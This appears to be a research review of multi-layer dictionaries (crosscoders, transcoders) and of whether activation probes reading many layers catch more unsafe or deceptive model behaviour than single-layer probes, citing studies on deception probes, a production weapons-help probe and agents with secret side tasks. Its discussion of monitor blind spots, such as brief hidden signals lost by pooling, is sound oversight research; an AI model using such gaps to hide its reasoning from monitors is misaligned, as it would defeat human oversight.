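Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a multi-layer autoencoder by treating the state at each layer as a separate training example:

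z_l = ReLU(TopK(Eh_l + b))

ĥ_l = Dz_l + b′

loss = ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² / Var(h_l) + a small term that revives unused features

The encoder E and decoder D are the same at every layer, so a feature has one direction throughout the network. TopK keeps only the k largest activations (k = 32 in the main experiments) instead of penalizing active features. Dividing by the variance keeps the longer states of late layers from dominating the loss.

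A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, gives each feature a single activation for the whole stack of layers:

z = ReLU(E_1h_1 + ... + E_Lh_L + b)

ĥ_l = D_lz + b_l

loss = Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(‖d_(i,1)‖ + ... + ‖d_(i,L)‖)

The vector d_(i,l) is the direction of feature i at layer l, so a feature can change direction with depth. In effect, two layers share a feature in a crosscoder if it occurs on the same inputs, while a multi-layer autoencoder also requires the same direction. But a single activation can't show at which layer a feature appeared for a particular token. Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design, which joined the states into one long vector, and dropped it partly for this reason.

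The cross-layer transcoder describes what the model computes instead of what its states contain. An ordinary transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), learns to imitate a feed-forward block by predicting the block's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature contribute to later blocks as well:

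z_l = JumpReLU(E_lx_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l)z_1 + D_(2→l)z_2 + ... + D_(l→l)z_l

loss = Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c‖d_(l,i)‖z_(l,i))

Here x_l is the stream as it enters the feed-forward block and y_l is the block's output. JumpReLU returns zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. The vector d_(l,i) concatenates all the output directions of one feature, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty approximately counts active features.

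This design takes a lot of compute to train because each layer needs a separate decoder for itself and for every later layer. A 32-layer model needs 32 encoders and 528 decoders, compared with 32 of each for separate transcoders. Barez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3,844 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train a full set for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

### Do features switch on and stay on?

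Because the residual stream carries old content forward, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active after that. They trained multi-layer autoencoders on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. But on a single prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", many features were active at only one layer, which could differ between tokens or prompts.

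To measure this, they turned each feature's activations at a token into a distribution over layers:

P(layer = l | token t, feature j) = z_j(h_(t,l)) / Σ_k z_j(h_(t,k))

They then compared the variance of the layer number within single tokens with its variance over all the tokens on which the feature was active:

ratio = E[Var(layer | feature, token)] / E[Var(layer | feature)]

If a feature is active only at layer 4 for half of its tokens and only at layer 8 for the rest, the variance of its active layer is 4 over all tokens but zero within each token, so the ratio is 0. If the feature is equally active at layers 4 through 8 on every token, both variances are 2 and the ratio is 1.

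The measured ratios were roughly 1 to 10%. A feature that switched on at a random layer of a 24-layer model and stayed on at constant strength would have a ratio of about 59%, so the original expectation was wrong for these autoencoders.

One possible explanation is that information stays in the stream but changes direction, so that a different feature represents it at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by translating every state into the final layer's coordinates with the tuned lens. Feature activity within a token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. They also looked for duplicate features by comparing directions and found few. This check would miss duplicates whose directions differ a lot.

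The method itself may also turn features off. It rescales every state to a standard size and keeps only 32 features for each. As the stream grows, an old feature of constant length makes up less of the rescaled state, so it can drop out of the top 32 while still being present. The results therefore don't show that the model erases most features after one layer.

They do show that similar neighbouring states don't guarantee a shared dictionary. The table gives the percentage of variance that autoencoders failed to reconstruct in Pythia 70M. Each row shows one autoencoder tested on the first five layers.

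| Trained on | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7% | 38% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Layer 3 | 65% | 43% | 10% | 44% | 61% |
| Layer 5 | 87% | 78% | 57% | 40% | 14% |
| All layers | 7% | 11% | 12% | 10% | 14% |

A dictionary trained on all five layers does almost as well on each one as a dictionary trained only on that layer. A dictionary trained on one layer does badly even on the next, so a single set of directions can cover all five layers only if its training includes them.

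The effect of model size is less certain. Lawson and colleagues also divided the average variance for one feature, over all its tokens, by the variance over all features together. This ratio ranged from 54 to 88% and broadly rose with model size, which fits their finding that neighbouring states are more alike in larger Pythia models. An entropy-based measure also rose slightly. But the share of layers at which a feature was regularly active did not rise, and that measure depends strongly on what counts as regular.

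Crosscoders support a similar conclusion with a looser definition of a shared feature. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. But it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. Most of its features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side, often fading gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce but still drifted substantially, so the residual stream was not just carrying the features unchanged.

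A feature that writes to many layers may still read from very few. *fmxcoders*, a paper on a modified crosscoder, reports that the output weights of standard crosscoder features are spread evenly over the layers, but that on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. Features that depend on so few layers tend to detect surface patterns such as digits, while features that draw on more layers more often match concepts such as US states.

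A good crosscoder also doesn't explain how the model uses its features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. When the researchers kept only the largest feature's contribution to each neuron in one feed-forward block, they retained 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Training with an added penalty on interactions between features raised this to 63%, so the low figure partly results from how researchers train crosscoders.

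### Removing what the earlier layer predicts

Instead of sharing one dictionary, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, kept a separate autoencoder for each selected layer but removed most of the repetition from its training data. They first fitted an affine map, meaning a matrix A and a constant vector c, that predicts a later state from an earlier one. The later autoencoder then learned only what the map missed:

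r = h_later − (Ah_earlier + c)

To rebuild the later state, they added the predicted part back:

ĥ_later = Aĥ_earlier + c + r̂

The researchers did this in Pythia 1.4B for four layers spaced six apart and compared the result with four ordinary autoencoders. The residualised version rebuilt less of the states' variance at every sparsity setting, 78 to 86% compared with 82 to 90% for the ordinary autoencoders. But when the researchers replaced all four states with rebuilt ones, the residualised version generally preserved the model's predictions better.

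The advantage depended on the test. When each autoencoder received clean states from an undisturbed run, the residualised version did better at every setting. With 320 active features per layer, the model's loss was 2.40, against 2.26 for the untouched model. When each autoencoder received states already altered by the earlier replacements, the residualised version did better with 160 or 320 features, but the ordinary one did better at the sparsest settings. In Gemma 2 9B, with 160 features per layer, such replacements raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised autoencoders and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

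Part of the advantage may come from an unequal comparison. Each replacement overwrites the whole state, so with clean inputs only the last one should affect the output. The residualised version rebuilds that state from its own features plus those of the three earlier layers, so it can use up to four times as many features. A fairer test would compare variance and loss at the last layer, with equal numbers of features.

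A dictionary can explain more variance yet preserve less of the model's performance, because later layers may not use the parts of a state that vary most. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first has a variance of 100, and no later layer uses it. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first number explains 99% of the variance but loses the answer. One that reconstructs the second number fully and captures 90% of the first number's variance explains 90% of the total but keeps the answer.

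Variance also depends on the coordinates researchers use to measure it. When Lawson and colleagues added the tuned lens to their autoencoder for Pythia 410M, the unexplained variance, now measured in the lens's coordinates, fell from 8.1% to 7.3%. But substituting the rebuilt states raised the model's loss by 0.83, compared with 0.41 without the lens. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has kept a small signal a monitor needs.

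Using loss on ordinary text instead of variance doesn't fully solve this, because a rare behaviour hardly affects that loss either. Which dictionary works better also depends on the task. In Gemma, a classifier allowed only one feature was right 84.0% of the time with residualised autoencoders and 78.6% with ordinary ones. But in Pythia, ordinary autoencoders were usually better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the useful signal.

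### Why merge repeated features?

Ameisen and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer. They replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoder features and draw a graph whose arrows show how strongly each active feature affects later ones. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one piece of information can appear as a long chain of near-identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced all of these to features in layer 1.

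Merging also makes the graphs more robust because it shortens the paths, and a path breaks if the dictionary lacks a feature for any of its steps. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The merged features also approximated the model more accurately.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer graph can be wrong about the model's mechanism even when it gives the right output. In the graph from separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model works that way.

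### How a transcoder can skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that this risk is systematic. A feature in an early layer can write directly to a late one, so the transcoder can describe a multi-step computation as a single step. The researchers' longer post on LessWrong demonstrates this with a hand-built two-layer network.

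The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

p = ReLU(a − b − 1), q = ReLU(b − a − 1), r = ReLU(c − d − 1), s = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Its second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

t = ReLU(p + q + r + s − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the first four neurons equal 1, so t = 1. Otherwise t = 0. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight were each active on one of the four inputs where t = 1, and wrote that value directly into the second layer's output.

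The same kind of shortcut can be written in one line. The rule ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) equals 1 for the input (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 for the other 15. The sum of four such rules, one for each yes case, gives the right t for every training input. The table compares this sum with the real network.

| Case | (a, b, c, d) | (p, q, r, s) | Real t | t from one-step rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
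| One pair differs | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both pairs differ, p erased before layer 2 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| An input outside the training set | (2, −1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The one-step description fails in the last two rows because t depends on the first layer's results. A commenter on the post suggested a test like the one in the last row, arguing that an unfaithful description matters mainly when it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms could produce the same outputs even on new inputs, so they consider faithfulness a stricter requirement than correct predictions.

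The toy example shows that training can find a shortcut, but not that the shortcut is the sparsest description. The usual explanation is that the shortcut is sparser, because one active feature replaces three neurons when both pairs differ. But averaged over all 16 inputs, features that copied the network's five neurons would need only 1.25 activations per input, while the trained transcoder used about two.

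The argument about the training penalty is more general. A feature that writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers has a combined output length of 3, because lengths at right angles add by the Pythagorean theorem, while nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. The tanh function further limits the penalty for the extra outputs by capping each feature's penalty at λ. Once an early feature is active, making it write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

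Two measurements on language models fit this argument. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders they trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the traced influence on the answer came from the first two layers when using a cross-layer transcoder, but came about equally from all depths when using separate ones. The Gemma comparison is weaker because it used existing transcoders from two projects.

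The choice of tool can also change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma 2 2B can complete the list of permissions in the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model looks up a memorised text. The graph from separate transcoders also includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

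This is good evidence that the general features exist and affect the output, and the researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph. It doesn't prove the rest of the separate transcoders' account. The researchers accept that the model may rely on a lookup and that separate transcoders may add steps that aren't in the model.

### Checking the graph against the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their graphs in several ways. When they replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with the features of their largest transcoder for it, the top prediction matched the original on 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add the remaining errors back and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism.

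Interventions are more informative. The researchers suppressed features and ranked the effects on other features. This ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by influence in the graph. They also perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These graphs are therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than for long chains of effects.

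A good correlation doesn't rule out skipped steps in the graph. If feature A causes B and B causes C, suppressing A changes C whether or not the graph shows B. To test for a skipped step, one has to change A while holding B at its normal value. If C no longer responds, the effect runs through B. The LessWrong post recommends a similar test, which breaks the connection between two layers and checks whether the behaviour persists.

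The post also suggests penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's output vectors, as Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder does. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers would then count as length 9 in the penalty instead of 3. The researchers had not tested this, but a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next five layers or so. This would reduce the compute needed for training and block the longest shortcuts, but a transcoder could still skip steps within those five layers.

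## What multi-layer monitors gain and what they miss

The worry about pooling leads to a prediction that researchers can test. Take two monitors with the same model, the same tokens and the same training examples. One reads a pooled summary of the layers, such as their mean, and the other has access to each layer separately. If pooling discards evidence that a monitor needs, then

recall with separate layers − recall with the pooled summary > 0

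when both monitors have the same false-positive rate on new inputs. Recall is the share of positive cases a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake.

Researchers have mostly compared one layer with several instead. Those comparisons are still relevant to the worry, because a single layer's state is already a sum of the outputs of the layers before it. But a monitor that reads several layers can also do better because it has more weights, or because its designers didn't have to guess which layer to read.

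### The best layer moves

The best layer to probe can be hard to guess, as measurements of evaluation awareness in 11 models showed in June 2026. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, linear probes recovered it best from late layers in the smaller models and from early layers in the larger ones. An engineer who reused a small model's best depth in a large one would therefore probe the wrong layers. The signal would also seem to weaken as models grew, partly because it had moved to earlier layers.

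A monitor that reads every layer doesn't have to choose one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. The method describes each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. These angles can be computed with any model, so a probe trained on one model also runs on another. In the test below, the probes had to predict whether a safety classifier would label another model's reply unsafe, for prompts from two collections.

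| Layers used for the angles | AUROC on BeaverTails | AUROC on Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, at 80% of the depth | 0.851 | 0.804 |
| One layer, chosen using labelled data from other models | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| All layers | 0.864 | 0.836 |

Using all the layers worked at least as well as choosing one carefully. The differences are small, though, and the all-layer result on BeaverTails has a standard error of 0.046 over three runs.

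### Stacked scores against the best single layer

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, ran the most careful comparison of one layer with many. They used nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 families, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tried to separate safe from unsafe prompts in seven benchmarks, using the states at the last token of the prompt.

For the single-layer monitor, they trained a probe at every layer and picked the best one using part of the training data. This matters because picking it on the test data would have flattered the single layer. One multi-layer monitor stacked the scores of all these probes. Another also stacked scores but used a simpler one, the position of the state along the line between the average safe state and the average unsafe state:

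q_l = v_l · h_l, where v_l = (μ_safe − μ_unsafe) / ‖μ_safe − μ_unsafe‖

Both μ terms are averages over the training prompts at layer l. A third monitor was an LSTM, a small network that processed the updates one at a time in order of depth. The last monitor was Geometry-Lite, which reduces each prompt's scores to 39 summary numbers.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 3% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | AUROC on an unseen benchmark |
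|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| Stacked class-mean scores | 0.911 | 46.6% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| LSTM on updates | 0.945 | 56.7% | 69.4% | 0.897 |
| Stacked trained scores | 0.954 | 64.1% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

Stacking trained scores across layers beat the best single layer in all nine models, by 0.006 (Llama 70B) to 0.024 (the smallest Qwen3), but stacking class-mean scores did worse than the best single layer in every model. So reading more layers does not help by itself, and on familiar benchmarks, how the monitor scored each layer mattered more.

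The gain from stacking looks much larger at a low false-positive rate. AUROC rose by 0.013, while at 3% false positives the monitor caught almost eight more of every hundred unsafe prompts, which is the gain that matters to an operator. The difference is partly one of scale, since an AUROC of 0.941 leaves little room for improvement. The two gains are similar in relative terms, as stacking removed about 22% of the ranking errors that AUROC counts and about 18% of the misses at 3% false positives.

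The last column comes from training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh. Here stacking gained about 0.047, and the class-mean version caught up with the trained one. On Toxic-chat, the collection of real conversations mentioned above, the class-mean scores reached 0.877, against 0.799 for stacked trained scores and 0.751 for the single layer. On BeaverTails, the class-mean scores were the worst of the three.

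Sim and Park explain this by how well each kind of score separates safe from unsafe. They measured separation as the gap between the average safe and unsafe scores, divided by the spread within each class. When the unseen benchmark was one of the three hardest, the separation of the trained scores fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the unseen one. The separation of the class-mean scores fell from 1.06 to 0.95. The trained probes had evidently learned details that did not carry over. Because the 2.80 comes from the benchmarks the probes learned from, some of the drop may be ordinary overfitting and not an effect of the new benchmark.

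The one real gap in the comparison is that the probes differ in size. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single-layer probe has 4,096 weights, while the stack has about 131,000. Combining 32 probes usually reduces random error even if they all read the same layer, and Sim and Park did not test 32 probes on one layer. Their results include a single-layer class-mean probe that scored 0.907 on average, against 0.911 for the stacked version, which suggests that extra layers add little when the scoring method stays the same. But the single-layer version read a different token, and the averages hide large differences between models, since stacking helped all three Gemma models and hurt all three Llama models.

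### Position across layers, or movement between them?

Geometry-Lite's 39 numbers also make it possible to test what the extra layers contribute. Some describe position, such as the final score, the most unsafe score at any layer, and the share of layers where the prompt falls on the unsafe side. Others measure movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next. The rest describe the shape of the path, including the first layer where the score crosses the boundary.

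| Numbers used | AUROC | AUROC on an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Movement only | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| All 39 | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Position alone did as well as everything combined. The only hint that movement helps was on the three hardest unseen benchmarks, where adding it raised recall at a 5% false positive rate from 29.8% to 30.4%.

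This counts against the worry, at least for harmful prompts. If an unsafe prompt looks unsafe at many layers, a summary of those layers should keep most of the evidence. But the movement result is weaker than it seems, because each layer has its own probe. Leaving out constants, the change in a trained score from one layer to the next is

w_(l+1)·h_(l+1) − w_l·h_l = w_(l+1)·f_(l+1) + (w_(l+1) − w_l)·h_l

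Only the first term on the right comes from what the new layer wrote. The second comes from the change of probe, and it can be large even if the layer wrote nothing. So the poor result for movement is only weak evidence about monitors that read updates. The LSTM did read them, and it beat the best single layer slightly on familiar benchmarks and by a wide margin on unseen ones. But it is also a much more flexible classifier than a linear probe, so the updates may not be why it did better.

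A more basic problem is that the labels don't record the order in which signals appear across layers. Suppose that on one unsafe prompt, the model represents the danger at layer 10 and begins to form a refusal at layer 20, while on another, the refusal begins first. Both prompts are labeled "unsafe", so the order doesn't help a classifier predict the label, and a monitor that discards the order gets the same AUROC as one that keeps it. An experiment with one safe-or-unsafe label per prompt cannot reveal this loss, however many models and benchmarks it covers.

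### When extra layers add nothing

Bakker and Louizos also trained ordinary probes, without anchors, on the concatenated states of all layers and compared them with probes on one layer at 80% of the depth, in six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The task was again to predict a safety classifier's verdict on the model's reply. Before training the probes, they averaged each layer's states over the reply's tokens.

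| Probe | BeaverTails, one layer | BeaverTails, all layers | Toxic-chat, one layer | Toxic-chat, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Small neural network | 0.925 | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.729 |

The extra layers made no clear difference to linear probes, but they made small neural networks with 64 hidden units noticeably worse. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input needs different regularisation (penalties that keep a classifier's weights small), but they did not isolate the cause.

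Overfitting seems likely to me given the numbers involved.

Each probe had 600 training prompts, and in most of the models only 2 to 7% of the BeaverTails replies were unsafe, leaving at most a few dozen positive examples. The small network's first layer has about 262,000 weights when its input is one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and 8.4 million when its input is all 32.

The linear results fit this explanation on a separate trivia task, where the probe had to identify the right answer to a multiple-choice question just before the model replied. With a weak penalty on its weights, the all-layer probe was no better than the single-layer one on most of the six datasets. With the strongest penalty, it was slightly better on all six, by 0.001 to 0.008. Gains that small could easily be chance, but the single-layer probe also had an advantage, because its 80% depth was justified partly by plots of test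 results at every depth.

The anchor method comes closer to testing a pooled summary. For the all-layer version, Bakker and Louizos concatenate the states into one long vector g and compute its angle to each anchor a. The cosine of this angle is

cos(g(x), g(a)) = (h_1(x)·h_1(a) + ... + h_L(x)·h_L(a)) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖)

The numerator adds up the layers' contributions, so the result doesn't show which layers resemble the anchor. The method therefore pools the layers, even though it starts by concatenating them. The states also aren't corrected for length, so longer ones count for more. If the stream grew by 4.5% per layer, as in much of GPT-2 XL, the last eight of 32 layers would supply 54% of the squared length.

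Pooling angles from all layers gave almost the same results as using angles from one layer. On mathematics problems, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether it would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.818 for all layers and 0.816 for one. Safety probes trained on one of the two prompt collections and tested on the other averaged 0.779 whether they used all layers or one.

The comparison with separate layers is less direct because the pooled version also replaced the states with 600 angles. On the safety task, the pooled angles scored 0.949 and 0.875, which is 0.012 and 0.017 below the linear probe on the concatenated states. These lower scores are consistent with pooling hiding information, but the switch to angles alone could explain such a small loss.

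Pooling did much better in one test. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to recognise unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models to refuse such prompts and reran the original probes.

| AUROC lost after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, one layer | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.048 to 0.081 |
| Angles, one layer | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
| Angles, six layers together | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

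In the 7B model, angles from a single layer degraded more than an ordinary probe, so the benefit must come largely from using six layers together. Perhaps fine-tuning disturbed some layers more than others and summing across layers reduced the effect, though nobody has tested this. The single-layer figures are averages over the same six layers, so a well-chosen layer might have degraded less.

### Production and large-scale monitors

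*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic uses in production. The probe concatenates the activations of every layer at each token and checks all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sends about 5.5% of them to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the reply is blocked.

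The probe itself takes very little compute to run. With 46 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

To choose the layers, Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain weapons information. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe used all the layers, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. Every smaller selection of layers let more through.

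This is good evidence that extra layers help a real monitor, because the false-positive rate is low and the test cases come from people whose exchanges weren't in the classifiers' training data. But a probe on more layers also has more weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the layers from the effect of the weights. It also doesn't test averaging the states. A concatenated probe can subtract one layer from the next to isolate a brief signal, but the results don't show that this probe does.

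The extra layers may have helped here but not in Bakker and Louizos's experiments because of the amount of training data, the most obvious difference between the two studies. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their dataset because more examples no longer improved the probe, whereas Bakker and Louizos's 600 prompts are very few for a probe with more than 100,000 weights. This is only a guess, since the tasks and models also differ.

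Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes for the research organisation FAR.AI to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They used about 153,000 training transcripts and models of up to frontier size. All of their probes read six layers, spaced evenly between 30% and 90% of the depth, and they combine them in different ways:

| Probe | Tokens read | How it combines the layers |
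|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One | Averages the scores of separate linear probes |
| Neural-network ensemble | One | Averages the scores of separate small networks |
| Covariance probe | Many | Joins the layers at each token, compresses them, and uses the mean and covariance over tokens |
| Axial probe | Many | Uses a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers |

The main test was SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else too. On most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the two probes that read many tokens reached 0.98, the neural-network ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89.

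The two better probes read the layers jointly, but they also read more tokens than the ensembles, so their lead could come from either difference and doesn't establish that averaging scores loses information. Replacing the linear probes with small networks closes more than half of the gap between 0.89 and 0.98, with no change in layers or tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because Kimi K3 keeps earlier reasoning in its context, and apparently it did not. Another possible explanation, so far untested, is that Kimi K3 has no plain running sum, so any one depth may hold less of what came before.

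The probes that read many tokens were also consistently better at detecting when a model had changed its answer to follow a hint. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. None of these tests included a monitor that read only one layer, so they don't measure how much the other five layers contributed.

### Forecasts and activation readers

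*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain over a single layer. Its monitor reads the states just after the model's first generated token and predicts whether the finished reply will be harmful. At each layer, it keeps the coordinates that matter most to a linear probe, groups those that behave alike, and averages each group. A small neural network then takes the averages from all layers as input.

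On Llama 3.1 8B, the method had a mean F1 score of 73.1 over five benchmarks (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). The last layer alone scored 60.9. The single layer selected as best scored 59.9, lower than the last layer, which shows that selecting a layer from few examples can be unreliable.

The 12-point gain may reflect selection and grouping as well as the extra layers, because the single-layer probes used neither. A fairer baseline is a version that used the full states from many layers. On one benchmark, HarmEval, that version classified 74.4% of replies correctly, compared with 79.1% for the complete method, but the test set has only about 43 replies, so the difference is two replies.

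Extra layers can also help when a language model reads the activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) scored oracles on a set of tasks that included describing a model's reasoning and spotting how two models differ. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the score by about 0.025. Supplying layers 21 to 25 together improved it by about 0.05.

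By these figures, one well-chosen layer provides at most half of the benefit, although Bauer and colleagues advise that it provides most. Using five layers also gives the oracle five times as many activations to process, which slows training. More activations can help even when they come from the same layer. In a test of why a model was about to change its mind, an earlier oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. The gain from five layers therefore can't be credited to the layers themselves without comparing five layers at one token with one layer at five tokens, which keeps the number of activations equal.

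### Which losses are real?

The best-supported loss is the one from reading only one layer. It appears in all nine of Sim and Park's models and in Anthropic's probe, and it is large enough to matter at low false-positive rates. However, Bakker and Louizos found almost no loss with linear probes. It remains unclear how much of the loss comes from information missing at the chosen layer, and how much from having fewer weights or choosing the wrong layer.

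There is much less evidence that pooling itself loses information. None of these experiments compares the mean of the states with the same states kept separate. The pooled angles performed about as well as angles from one layer, and far better after fine-tuning, so the worry about pooling seems overstated for harmful prompts.

That may be because harmful prompts are an easy case. The offending words stay in the context, and many layers can represent them. A brief intermediate step, such as a decision to hide something, might leave much less for a monitor to detect. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers reverse parts of each other's output, and in Curth and colleagues' puzzles some right answers were readable only in the middle layers. These results make it plausible that a pooled monitor would miss such steps, but no one has yet shown one missing a dangerous signal that a layer-by-layer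 monitor caught.

A comparison of layers that uses only one training prompt could give a different result with another prompt. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare monitors that differ only in how they treat the layers. All would read the same tokens, but one would use a single layer, one the mean of the states across layers, one the stacked scores of probes on each layer, and one the concatenated states. Size is the hardest thing to match. A good control for the stack is 32 probes on the same layer, each trained on a different random half of the data. This control has exactly as many weights as 32 probes on different layers, so any remaining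 difference in performance should come from the layers. The concatenated probe needs a regularization penalty tuned on separate data, because otherwise the test would mostly measure overfitting.

The single layer also has to be chosen on data not used for the final score. Repeating the whole comparison with several training prompts would show whether the ranking of the monitors is stable.

The main result should be recall at a low false-positive rate, not AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on one layer of GLM-4.7-Flash for signs that an AI agent had falsified something. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Measuring recall at such rates requires many harmless examples. With 200 of them, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on only the two highest scores, whereas with 10,000 it depends on the highest hundred, and the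 true rate is then known to within about 0.2 percentage points. The threshold should also stay fixed when the monitor moves to a new kind of data, because an operator would rarely have the labels needed to reset it.

None of this would expose the loss of a brief signal unless the test data contained one. Researchers could plant signals by adding a known vector to recorded states at chosen layers. For a 32-layer model, the running sum makes the expected results easy to work out:

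| Planted signal | Last state | Mean of all states | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at layer 10 and kept | Full strength | 23/32 of full strength | Readable from layer 10 onwards |
| Written at layer 10 and erased at layer 12 | Absent | 2/32 of full strength | Readable at layers 10 and 11 |
| A at layer 10 and B at layer 20, or the reverse, each erased two layers later | Absent | Identical for both orders | Order readable |

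The last row is the decisive test for questions about order. A monitor on the mean should do no better than chance there, and if it does, something in the set-up has leaked the answer. The second row tests the earlier calculation of how much averaging weakens a brief signal. Real noise may be less correlated across layers than the calculation assumed, in which case the mean would do better than predicted.

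Recorded states keep the signal exactly as planted, but they don't show how the model would respond to it. In a live run, later layers might copy, amplify or cancel the signal, so the experiment needs a second version in which the model continues running from the altered state.

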